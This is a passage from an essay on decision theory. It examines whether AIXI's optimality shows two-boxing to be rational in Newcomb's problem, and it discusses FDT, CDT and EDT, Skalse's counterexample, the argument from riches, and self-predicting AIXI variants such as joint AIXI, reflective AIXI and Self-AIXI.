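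*A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* dismisses the last point, arguing that someone could just as well punish agents for using CDT. Two-boxers can answer that Newcomb's predictor does this, but she punishes any agent that two-boxes, whatever its decision theory. A CDT agent that wrongly believed its action would fill the box would one-box, and she would reward it.

The same two readings appear in a case Schwarz calls Procreation. An agent is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her miserable, but she would rather live miserably than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If she follows FDT too, she reasons that she would probably not exist if FDT recommended against having children. So she has the child and is miserable, while a CDT agent with the same father has no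 child and lives happily.

According to the reply, these two agents face different problems, because only one has a father who shares her decision theory. In the reply's alternative version, the father always follows the same theory as the agent.

| | FDT agent | CDT agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Father follows FDT | Miserable life | Happy life |
| Father follows the agent's theory | Miserable life | Probably never born |

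In Schwarz's version, both agents have the same father, just as two players can be given the same boxes. CDT does better in this version. FDT does better in the revised version, where the agents have the same relation to their fathers, just as a predictor can apply the same method to each player. The reply also considers a father who follows CDT whichever theory the agent follows, and claims that the FDT agent would then live happily while the CDT agent would not exist. This seems to be a mistake, since a father who follows CDT would probably have had no child in either case.

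In a comment on his own post, Schwarz proposes comparing theories by their results across many decision problems "no matter how these problems came about". By this measure, he expects selfish CDT agents to generally do better than selfish FDT agents, but he admits he cannot prove that the measure is the better one. A commenter on the reply quotes the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, who thinks agreeing on a measure is probably as hard as agreeing on a decision theory. The reply's author disagrees and says the payoffs in a problem already provide a clear measure.

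Payoffs measure how well each agent did, but they don't determine which situations we should compare. One of Schwarz's readers suggests treating each thought experiment as a computer program that takes a strategy as input and returns a score. To write the program, we would have to decide whether it fills the box before or after it reads the strategy. But that wouldn't show which program is the right test, and Schwarz replies that someone still has to decide what counts as passing.

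Schwarz is right that the word "fair" does not settle whether to hold the contents of the box fixed. But fairness can distinguish a predictor who examines every player from a rule that singles out AIXI. That distinction requires only that agents who make the same choice receive the same payoff. A defender of CDT can accept this requirement without giving up two-boxing.

### A problem for every decision theory

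Even when both players face the same boxes with the same contents, a rival can sometimes earn more than AIXI. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to construct such a case for any decision theory, labelled XDT. The agent may take either a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars or an opaque box, but not both. The agent knows that the opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds 2,000 dollars otherwise.

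If XDT recommends the transparent box, the opaque box contains 2,000 dollars, and an agent that takes the opaque box gets 1,000 dollars more than a follower of XDT. If XDT recommends the opaque box, that box is empty, and an agent that takes the transparent box gets 1,000 dollars more. If XDT permits either choice, the opaque box is also empty, so an agent that always takes the transparent box never gets less than a follower of XDT and may get more. So whatever XDT recommends, an agent following some other theory does at least as well and can do better.

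The person who sets up this problem only needs to work out what XDT recommends, and can then offer the same two boxes to everyone without having to predict each player's choice.

AIXI can take XDT's place. Let $w$ be the total weight of the programs that would pay AIXI 2,000 dollars for taking the opaque box. With one choice left, AIXI expects $2{,}000\,w$ dollars from that box and 1,000 from the transparent one. If $w$ is greater than 1/2, it takes the opaque box and gets nothing. If $w$ is less than 1/2, it takes the transparent box and misses the 2,000 dollars in the opaque one. Explaining the rule to AIXI might change $w$, but AIXI will still prefer the wrong box.

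No program could reliably apply this rule to AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable. But the opaque box must be either full or empty, and Hutter's theory covers both cases as ordinary environments. In one of them, a very simple rival earns 1,000 dollars more than AIXI. So AIXI can in general earn less than a rival whose box has the same contents, and it is only because of the particular box in Newcomb's problem that nobody earns more than AIXI when that box is empty.

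The reward in Skalse's problem depends only on which box the player takes, so any two agents that choose alike get the same amount, which is a reason not to call the problem unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game, in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent called Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while others may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with another agent's result in a game built around a copy of that agent. But they do not know a principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one agent into the corresponding problem for another.

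Skalse's problem is easy to convert, because we can build a separate pair of boxes against each player, using that player's own decision rule. A program that always takes the opaque box then gets nothing, and a program that always takes the transparent box gets 1,000 dollars. No player can get more than that, so AIXI does as well as possible if it takes the transparent box. But in Newcomb's problem, if every player faces a forecast of its own choice, the one-boxing program gets a million dollars and AIXI gets 1,000.

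### Same boxes, same observations, same beliefs

Skalse considers another response, which is that followers of XDT and of its rival are not really facing the same problem. They stand in front of the same boxes, but if they know which theory they follow, they will have different expectations about what they will do and what they will find. To assess this response, he distinguishes three ways in which two situations can be equivalent:

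- They are physically equivalent if the same actions are available and have the same consequences.
- They are experientially equivalent if both agents have made the same observations before choosing.
- They are epistemically equivalent if both agents give every proposition the same probability.

If only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem, the counterexample fails, because two agents that know their own theories will have different beliefs. But Skalse points out that many comparisons in Newcomb's problem would then fail too. A CDT agent that knows it will two-box can infer that the opaque box is empty, and an EDT agent that knows it will one-box can infer that it is full. We could no longer say that the EDT agent did better at the same problem, which Skalse thinks may be an unwelcome result. The comparison could hold only if the agents couldn't predict their own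 actions.

Physical equivalence can also fail in Newcomb's problem. Skalse cites the philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT, who argues that EDT and CDT agents do not have the same options. The EDT agent can choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and the CDT agent between nothing and $1,000. This is true if the comparison begins when the agents reach the boxes. If it begins before the predictor's visit, both agents face the same predictor, who is about to apply the same method.

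Premise 4 is not rescued by requiring that two agents have the same beliefs to face the same problem. This requirement rules out a program that always one-boxes, because the program has no beliefs. But it allows an exact copy of AIXI, with the same prior and history, plus a patch that makes it one-box whenever it plays this game. AIXI assigns no probability to its own actions, so the copy can keep all of AIXI's beliefs without drawing any conclusion from the patch.

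Suppose both give a weight of 0.9995 to programs in which the box is empty and 0.0005 to action-determined programs. One-boxing then has an expected reward of 500 dollars and two-boxing 1,000, so AIXI takes both boxes. The predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so AIXI gets 1,000 dollars, as it expected.

The patched copy one-boxes although its own beliefs favour two-boxing. The predictor has examined the patch and filled the box, so the copy gets a million dollars. The theorem still holds, since AIXI's policy has the higher expected reward according to the beliefs they share (1,000 dollars, against 500 for the copy's). But premise 4 is about what agents can actually earn, and the copy earns 999,000 dollars more than AIXI.

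## Whether earning less shows a choice to be irrational

Premise 4 of the argument from optimality is false when the predictor examines each player, because a one-boxing program then earns more than a two-boxing AIXI. Premise 5 is that if an agent fails and no other agent can do better, then no agent can choose rationally. This assumes that we can tell from what agents earn whether they choose rationally. Many one-boxers assume the same when they cite their winnings as proof that two-boxers choose badly.

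### The argument from riches

One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why, if they're so smart, they aren't rich. The philosopher David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, named his paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) after the taunt. The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012), call this the best-known argument for EDT. They stress that everyone can know in advance which choice has the better return. Someone who spends her rent on lottery tickets and wins has still been foolish, because she had no reason to expect the win. One-boxers do have reason to expect their winnings, because they know how accurate the predictor is.

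Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there was no million to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He follows Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), in which a rational agent asks what would happen if she performed each act. A good predictor of people can reward those who are about to choose irrationally, making them richer than those who choose well. Lewis prefers "pre-rewarded", since the money is in place before the choice and the choice does not cause it to be there.

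Earning more doesn't show that a choice is rational, as Wells shows in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* with a game he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if the player has blue eyes. Suppose that blue-eyed players usually one-box and the others usually two-box. The one-boxers will be far richer on average, yet each of them gives up 1,000 dollars for nothing. Even an EDT agent takes both boxes here, because she already knows her eye colour and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Slezak (2005) is therefore too quick to object, in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, that if "irrationality" is so well rewarded, it must be rational to act that way.

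Wells thinks that Newcomb's problem works the same way. If the predictor relies on a brain scan, one-boxers are rich because they tend to have the kind of brain that gets a full box. Supporters of one-boxing answer that Newcomb's predictor responds to what people will choose, unlike the being in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that rewards people for having a gene.

Wells does not deny that earnings are sometimes good evidence of how well people choose. In another of his games, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for 6,000 dollars or a bill for 4,000. Players can take the box for free or pay 3,000 dollars for it. Those who take it for free gain 1,000 dollars on average, and those who pay lose 2,000. Both groups have the same chance of getting the cheque, so the difference in their earnings reflects how well they choose.

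In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, who disagree about what equal chances would be in Newcomb's problem. Their predictor is right 90 per cent of the time. Their disagreement is easiest to see if we work out what each choice would earn on average over many games with the boxes that each of them finds.

| | With the boxes Erica finds | With the boxes Chloe finds |
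| --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxing | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Two-boxing | 901,000 | 101,000 |

Erica compares the $900,000 she earns from her boxes with the $101,000 Chloe earns from hers. Chloe compares the two choices within each column of the payoff table, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more in both. Chloe comes to think that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates, not counting wealth that was already waiting for the agent.

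### Lewis's standoff

Lewis would have liked both sides to agree that a good enough predictor can make rational people poorer than irrational ones, but he found that one-boxers can consistently deny it. He imagines the predictor announcing that he will now fill the opaque box only for people who are about to violate EDT. The players know this and trust his forecasts.

If one-boxing violates EDT in this new game, a player expects a million dollars from one-boxing and only 1,000 from two-boxing, so EDT favours one-boxing. If two-boxing violates EDT, she expects 1,001,000 dollars from two-boxing and nothing from one-boxing, so EDT favours two-boxing. If the choices are tied, neither violates EDT, so the predictor never leaves a million and two-boxing is better by 1,000 dollars. All three cases are contradictory, so nobody can run this game.

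A predictor can announce a reward for violating CDT, but not for violating EDT, because under EDT an expected reward for an act is a reason to perform it. Lewis concludes that the debate is a standoff, since each side can keep its own view of whether one-boxers' riches prove anything.

### When EDT agents are poorer

Lewis's result concerns a single choice, judged by what the agent knows when she makes it. EDT agents can still end up predictably poorer than others in games with several stages.

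Chloe challenges Erica with a simpler case, which Gallow takes from Gibbard and Harper. In an earlier round, the players could see what was in both boxes. Erica saw no million, while another player, Fred, saw the million and left the $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, although he went home richer than she did. She says they had different evidence, so they were not making the same choice.

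Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, gives an example in which this answer is not available. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and calls "up" or "down". A demon who has not seen the coin hears the call and guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted which call the player would make for each side of the coin, and he almost never gets this wrong. If the call tells him nothing, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs are:

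| Coin and call | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everybody calls "up" on heads. On tails, an EDT agent reasons that if she calls "down", the demon will have predicted it and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she calls "up", he will have predicted that and will guess at random, which gives her 34 on average, so she calls "down". But because she calls "down" on tails, the demon can infer heads when he predicts "up", so she gets only 40 on heads and averages 42 overall.

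Some versions of CDT, including one that Gallow has defended, recommend "up" on tails as well. An agent who follows one of these versions leaves the demon to guess at random and averages 127. The two agents have the same evidence when they see tails, so Erica's answer does not help.

If we replace the payoff of 400 with anything below 60, the EDT agent has the higher average. But that payoff is irrelevant to an agent who has seen tails, the only case where the two agents act differently. Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT cannot coherently use the argument from riches.

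Wells gives a similar example, in which EDT agents pay to avoid information. Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each of the four decision problems that Wells might have had in mind. Even if Ahmed is right, Weatherson's example still stands.

### An argument from the two-boxer's aims

*Two-boxing is irrational* defends one-boxing without comparing the wealth of different people. It considers a player who has decided to take both boxes and asks what her aim could be. The aim of getting more than nothing gives her no reason to prefer two boxes, because her evidence indicates that she will get a million if she takes only one. This leaves the aim of getting more than she would get if she took only one box.

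According to the paper, such a comparison can justify an act only if, given the agent's beliefs, it leads to an aim she can state without a "would". For example, a businessman wants to make more from a deal than his rival would have made in his place. He believes his rival would have made a million dollars, so he aims to make more than a million, which gives him a reason to turn down an easy 900,000. But the two-boxer, once she has decided, believes that the opaque box is empty and that she would get nothing by taking it alone. Her comparison therefore leads only to the aim of getting more than nothing, which does not favour two-boxing.

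The paper allows that a two-boxer could reject this principle, but she may not need to. Her aim could be to leave with all the money in the two boxes. She can state this aim without using the word "would", and two-boxing is certain to achieve it while one-boxing is certain not to. A supporter of the paper might answer that someone who cares only about money wouldn't want to empty the boxes for its own sake, but only because she would have less if she left something behind. But two-boxers have always relied on that comparison, and they think it is a good reason.

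### Judging an act and judging a design

A two-boxer can admit that one-boxers are the better kind of agent to build and still hold that one-boxing is irrational. Soares and Fallenstein's Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents shows how a judgement about which agent to build can differ from a judgement about which choice is rational.

If the other player cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $2p$ points and defecting $2p + 1$. A player who cooperates with probability $q$ can therefore expect

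$$V = 1 + 2p - q.$$

If we hold $p$ fixed, every increase in $q$ lowers the player's score, so she should defect. But a programmer who writes the code for both players sets $p$ and $q$ together. Putting $p = q$ gives

$$V = 1 + q,$$

which is highest when both players always cooperate.

Soares and Fallenstein think the player herself should also cooperate, since the copy is certain to make the same move. Defenders of CDT answer that she controls only her own move. Both sides accept the formula, but they disagree about whether a player should treat $p$ as fixed.

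Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against David Gauthier's view that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. Parfit holds that a good disposition can lead to irrational acts. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees this and realises that threats have become useless, so it was rational to take the drug. But while the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit thinks burning them is plainly irrational, even though it results from a state that was worth getting into.

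If Parfit is right, the fact that one-boxers are better designed for Newcomb's problem does not prove that one-boxing is rational. Someone who sides with Soares and Fallenstein can reply that burning the manuscripts does nothing to deter the robber, whereas an agent gets the million only if the predictor expects it to one-box.

Judging designs does not always favour EDT either. Soares and Fallenstein describe an honest researcher who can predict a trading program perfectly. There is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost the program 150 million dollars, and the researcher knows whether it has happened. He asks the program for 100 million dollars if either there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. An EDT agent that knows these rules pays when it gets the request, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal.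 It gets the request 99.6 per cent of the time and loses about 100.2 million dollars on average, including the cost of scandals. A program that refuses loses an average of only 0.6 million. An engineer should build the program that refuses, and CDT also recommends refusing.

AIXI's optimality theorem compares whole policies, but it does not evaluate designs in this sense, because AIXI's environments cannot represent how a forecast would change with the policy.

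### What follows under each theory

We can test the conclusion that no other agent can choose rationally in Newcomb's problem without having to decide between CDT and EDT. Suppose first that two-boxing is rational. If AIXI two-boxes, it chooses rationally, and its low earnings are no sign of failure, because 1,000 dollars was all it could have had once the predictor had left. But a CDT agent that takes both boxes because its choice cannot affect their contents is also rational, so AIXI is not the only agent that chooses rationally.

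Now suppose that one-boxing is rational. Then an EDT agent chooses rationally, and for the right reason, if she takes one box because she expects a million from doing so, whereas an AIXI that takes both boxes does not choose rationally. AIXI's optimality cannot make the EDT agent's choice irrational, because the optimality theorem ranks policies using AIXI's own prior, and nobody has shown that every rational agent must share that prior.

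AIXI might instead one-box, as some people expect. The EDT agent then chooses as well as AIXI if one-boxing is rational, and the CDT agent chooses better than AIXI if two-boxing is rational.

More generally, the conclusion is false on any theory that allows at least one of the two choices, as long as some agent other than AIXI can make that choice for reasons the theory accepts.

### A program that can only one-box

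A program that is hard-wired to one-box earns a million dollars, but it seems wrong to call its behaviour a rational choice, because it does not respond to anything that would make one-boxing a good or a bad idea. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an EDT agent will switch to two-boxing once the transparent box contains more than 980,000 dollars, while the program would one-box even if that box contained 10 million.

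The engineer who wrote the program may have chosen rationally. If she knew that it would play only Newcomb's problem, with the usual payoffs and a predictor who would read its code, she picked the design that earns the most. An EDT agent that works out its own answer is therefore a better counterexample to the claim about rational choice than a program whose answer someone else chose.

A simple program can pass the test. If it compares $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000$ with the sum in the transparent box plus $0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000$ and picks the larger, it would switch at the same point as the EDT agent. A human can do the same calculation, so any disagreement about whether such a small program really makes choices would not help the argument from optimality.

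### If the problem has no rational answer

The conclusion would be true if Newcomb's problem had no rational answer for anyone. Slezak calls it a pseudo-problem and cites the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, on whose work EDT is based. Jeffrey decided late in life that Newcomb's problem was not a genuine decision problem. He compared it to M. C. Escher's drawing of a staircase on which people keep climbing and arrive back where they started.

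Slezak tries to pinpoint the contradiction. The player wants to choose the opposite of what the demon predicts, and the demon predicts whatever she chooses. She therefore wants to choose the opposite of what she chooses, which is impossible. Slezak compares this to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false."

This contradiction arises only for a player who tries to make the forecast wrong, for example by getting the demon to expect one-boxing and then taking both boxes. Most players have no such plan. A one-boxer who expects a full box does what she thinks the demon predicted, and so does a two-boxer who expects an empty one. Slezak describes how a laboratory could run the game. Electrodes would pick up brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, and a computer would use it to settle the contents of the box. He thinks the experiment would show that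 it is futile to include a forecast of our own behaviour in our deliberations. But if a laboratory can run the game, the rules of the game do not contradict each other.

Another view is that the rules are consistent but every choice is irrational. This is at least plausible for another game in Gallow's dialogue, which works like Death in Damascus. A predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time predicts which of two doors the player will choose and puts 100 dollars behind the other, so a CDT agent always has a reason to change her mind. Newcomb's problem does not have this structure, because a CDT agent who has decided on two boxes still prefers two boxes, and an EDT agent who has decided on one has no reason to regret it.

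Slezak's argument does not depend on AIXI, and if it were right, it would apply to AIXI as much as to any other agent. We could therefore delete the first four premises of the argument from optimality without weakening the case for its conclusion.

### If "rational" means "does what AIXI does"

Defining a rational choice as the one AIXI would make doesn't save the conclusion either. If AIXI two-boxes, this definition makes one-boxers irrational, but they dispute that AIXI's choice is right. The definition therefore assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

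Defining a rational choice as the one AIXI would make does not even show that no other agent can choose rationally in Newcomb's problem. If AIXI takes both boxes, anyone else who takes both is also rational by that definition. To exclude them, the definition would have to require a rational agent to be AIXI, which would make every human choice irrational, even a sensible one such as coming in out of the rain.

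The definition also doesn't specify which AIXI it refers to. Versions with different universal machines may choose differently, so one-boxing could be rational by one version's standard and irrational by another's.

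## Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its action as coming from outside the world, so it cannot use the action as evidence about a predictor's forecast. Several researchers, including Hutter, have tried to put the agent inside the world it models by letting it assign probabilities to its own actions. Most of these agents still plan much as AIXI does, by averaging over the percepts that might follow each action. They differ from AIXI mainly in the probabilities they assign to those percepts, and for some of them this changes what they do in Newcomb's problem.

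### Evidential and causal planning over several steps

Everitt and colleagues extend their causal model of Newcomb's problem to an agent that acts several times. The agent has an accurate model $\mu$ of its world, which gives some probability to each action the agent could take. The agent does not know the hidden state $s$, such as what the opaque box contains.

The agent values an action by adding the reward in the next percept to the value of what follows, and averaging over the percepts that might come. Let $h$ be the history, $a$ the action under consideration and $\pi$ the policy the agent will follow afterwards. There are three candidates for the probability of the next percept $e$:

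$$P_{\text{action}}(e) = \sum_s \mu(s \mid h, a)\,\mu(e \mid s, h, a)$$

$$P_{\text{policy}}(e) = \sum_s \mu(s \mid h, a, \pi)\,\mu(e \mid s, h, a, \pi)$$

$$P_{\text{causal}}(e) = \sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\,\mu(e \mid s, h, a)$$

The first two formulas are sequential forms of EDT. An action-evidential agent treats its next action, but no later one, as evidence about the hidden state. A policy-evidential agent also treats its later actions as evidence, including those it would take in situations that may never arise. The third formula is the sequential form of CDT, in which only the past is evidence. CDT has no separate policy version, because an agent that regards its actions as interventions learns nothing about the hidden state from them, however many it plans.

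One of the paper's examples adds a contract to Newcomb's problem. Before the forecast, the agent can pay 300,000 dollars to sign a contract that makes it pay another 2,000 dollars if it two-boxes. If it signs, the predictor will expect it to one-box. If it does not sign, the predictor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and before the agent acts, the model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to the box being full.

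| Policy | Value under either form of EDT | Value under CDT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign and one-box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign and two-box | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse and one-box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse and two-box | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential agents refuse the contract and one-box anyway. The causal agent pays 300,000 dollars to sign it, and then one-boxes because taking the extra 1,000 dollars would cost it 2,000. Its calculation also undervalues the contract, because the figure of 501,000 dollars assumes an even chance that the box is full. A good predictor would almost always leave the box empty for an agent that was going to two-box.

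In the version where the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing, the two forms of EDT assign different values to the plan of looking and then one-boxing whatever it sees. For a policy-evidential agent, the plan is worth $990,000, because being an agent that would carry it out is evidence that the box is full. For an action-evidential agent, it is worth only $500,000, because looking is not evidence about what the box contains. But neither agent would stick to the plan after looking. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent will still prefer when it has to act, so even the policy-evidential agent cannot adopt this one.

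Treating actions as evidence can also lower an agent's utility. Suppose that half of all agents have a parasite that makes them fond of cats. The parasite lowers utility by 10, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. Infected agents pet a kitten 80 per cent of the time and healthy ones 20 per cent. An EDT agent values petting at −7 and not petting at −2, so it does not pet the kitten. A CDT agent values them at −4 and −5, so it does. Petting does not cause the infection, so the EDT agent forgoes 1 unit of utility without reducing its chance of being infected.

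In a longer version, the agent can first give up 4 units to have a doctor remove the parasite. The action-evidential agent expects −4.3 if it skips the doctor, so it goes. The policy-evidential agent expects −3.5 if it skips the doctor, because it knows that it would not pet a kitten if it met one and takes this as a sign of good health. It therefore stays at home, even though resolving not to pet kittens doesn't remove a parasite.

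Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by how much utility they get. By this standard, CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem and EDT does badly in the kitten problem, so they conclude that neither is the final answer. Their agents start with an accurate model, so they do not prove a counterpart of AIXI's optimality theorem for agents that learn. Each agent's policy is by definition optimal according to its own value function.

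### Joint AIXI

A learning agent that treats its actions as evidence needs hypotheses about its actions. AIXI's programs receive actions and put out percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, whose hypotheses generate the entire history, actions included. If hypothesis $\nu_i$ has initial weight $w_i$, joint AIXI gives the next percept the probability

$$\xi(e \mid h, a) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid h, a), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}.$$

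Here $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability of the history and the action under hypothesis $i$. A hypothesis gains weight if it made the action likely, whereas AIXI's programs gain or lose weight only through percepts. Wyeth and Hutter describe the result as a kind of action-evidential decision theory.

They do not apply joint AIXI to Newcomb's problem, but a small example shows what changes. Suppose joint AIXI gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In one, the box is full and the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99. In the other, the box is empty and the agent two-boxes with probability 0.99. When joint AIXI considers one-boxing, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.99, so it values one-boxing at 990,000 dollars. It values two-boxing at 11,000 dollars in the same way. AIXI would keep the weights equal and value one-boxing at 500,000 dollars and two-boxing at 501,000.

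Joint AIXI can therefore one-box without believing that its action fills the box. It only needs to believe that the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher if it one-boxes than if it two-boxes. It may also learn more than AIXI from watching other people play, since AIXI learns nothing that way about how its own box depends on its action. Joint AIXI's hypotheses have to generate everyone's choices, including its own. A short hypothesis might use one rule for all players, in which some fact about a player explains both the choice and the forecast. Joint AIXI's own choice would then be evidence about its box, just as other players' choices would be evidence about their boxes.

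Versions of AIXI that predict their own actions have a weaker guarantee of learning than AIXI does. In perhaps the simplest environment, the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward. AIXI's mixture gives this copying environment some weight $c$ from the start. Since the copying environment predicts every percept with certainty, the probability that the mixture gives to the whole series of percepts never falls below $c$, however long the series.

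Joint AIXI has no such lower limit. Wyeth and Hutter use a theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane published in 2011. It shows that there is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it, but Solomonoff's universal distribution keeps giving the repeated bit a probability that falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. If we read the first bit of each pair as an action and the second as a percept, this sequence is a history of the copying environment. Suppose the shortfall is at least 10 per cent. Each time it recurs, the probability of the whole series of percepts is multiplied by 0.9 or less. After 50 recurrences that probability is at most about half a per cent, and it eventually falls below any positive number.

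Joint AIXI's hypotheses have to predict actions as well as percepts, and the actions in this sequence follow no computable pattern. A hypothesis that correctly describes the copying can therefore lose weight to one that predicts percepts worse but happens to predict the actions better.

Wyeth and Hutter discuss a repair called normalisation. The universal distribution's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1 because a program may stop producing output. The shortfall is the probability that no bit follows. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum, so 0.85 and 0.01, for example, become about 0.99 and 0.01. With this change, another theorem from the 2011 paper implies that joint AIXI learns to predict any computable deterministic environment that keeps sending percepts, whatever the actions are.

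Together, the two theorems show that joint AIXI without normalisation fails in the copying environment because it keeps giving some probability to receiving no digit at all, not because it keeps expecting the wrong digit. Wyeth and Hutter think normalisation is unlikely to fix the problem in environments that involve chance, though nobody has settled the question.

The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions to make prediction fail, but joint AIXI picks its actions to get reward and may never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's own policy is not among its hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove a better result. They do not know whether joint AIXI would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

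A series of Newcomb games against an infallible predictor has the same form as the copying environment, since the content of the box always matches the choice. With normalisation, joint AIXI will therefore learn what to expect from the choices it makes. If it always two-boxes, it will learn to expect an empty box, but the theorem does not cover what it expects from one-boxing.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that retains AIXI's guarantee. It uses only each joint hypothesis's predictions of percepts, and updates the hypotheses' weights only on percepts. It gives every series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it. They suggest that it gives some weight to both CDT and EDT, but evaluates them by CDT's standards.

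### Reflective oracles

AIXI has a related problem when it meets another AIXI. No program can compute what the other will do, so neither AIXI's hypotheses include a world with two AIXIs. Game theorists say that a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some weight to what is really happening. Meulemans and colleagues explain why it is hard to give two Bayesian players such beliefs. If the first player adds the second player's policy to her hypotheses, her beliefs change, and so does her best policy. The second player then has to add her new policy to his hypotheses, which changes his best policy, and so on.

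A reflective oracle avoids this circularity. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $q$?" It may answer at random when the probability is exactly $q$, so a program can't refute it by asking about itself and doing the opposite. Suppose a program asks whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, outputs 0 if the answer is yes, and outputs 1 otherwise. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

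Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can approximate some of them ever more closely. They also solved the grain-of-truth problem for agents like AIXI by replacing AIXI's programs with programs that can consult a reflective oracle. An agent that is Bayes-optimal for this larger class, called reflective AIXI, can be simulated by a program in the class, so its hypotheses include environments that contain other such agents.

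Given a grain of truth, each agent's predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs. In repeated games where all players see every move and know their own payoffs, a theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer implies that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing policy alone. In more general environments, players may keep false beliefs about actions they never try, so the convergence result is weaker.

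Reflective AIXI still reasons causally when it plays against its own copy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting alone gives the defector 3. Reflective AIXI can consider the hypothesis that its opponent is also reflective AIXI, and can even predict the opponent's move. But its own move is still an input to that hypothesis, and changing the input does not change the opponent's move. On this hypothesis, defecting earns one point more than cooperating, whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues accordingly classify reflective AIXI as a "decoupled" agent, meaning that its beliefs about its environment do not depend on its beliefs about its own policy.

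A decoupled agent can still cooperate, but for a causal reason. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives enough weight to an environment that copies its actions. It believes that cooperating will make its opponent cooperate. The belief is false, since the opponent is a separate agent that has already chosen, but two such agents can settle into cooperation and never see evidence against this belief. The copying environment plays the same role as an action-determined program in Newcomb's problem.

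Newcomb's predictor can also use a reflective oracle to find out what reflective AIXI will do, so reflective AIXI can include a world with this predictor among its hypotheses. In that world, the predictor fills the opaque box based on the oracle's output about reflective AIXI's policy, so the box's content is the same whichever action the world's program receives as input. If this fixed-content hypothesis has nearly all the weight, reflective AIXI takes both boxes. The predictor has left the opaque box empty, and reflective AIXI gets the 1,000 dollars it expected. A program that always one-boxes still earns a thousand times as much, even though reflective AIXI's beliefs contain a grain of truth.

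Wyeth and Hutter nevertheless regard reflective AIXI as an excellent approach to putting an agent inside its world, partly because a randomized program can approximate its choices more closely the longer it runs. Their main reservation is that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power. Their praise is compatible with classifying it as decoupled, because it can understand a world in which other agents model it but does not treat its own choice as evidence about them.

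### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt, Hutter and others introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environments, $\xi$, and adds a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, with which it predicts its own future actions. AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead and chooses

$$a = \arg\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a),$$

where $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a)$ is the total reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts.

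This can still lead to far-sighted behaviour. At first, Self-AIXI may expect to act more or less at random later, and its choice is a one-step improvement on that. Once $\zeta$ has learned to predict these improved choices, improving on them by another step amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on.

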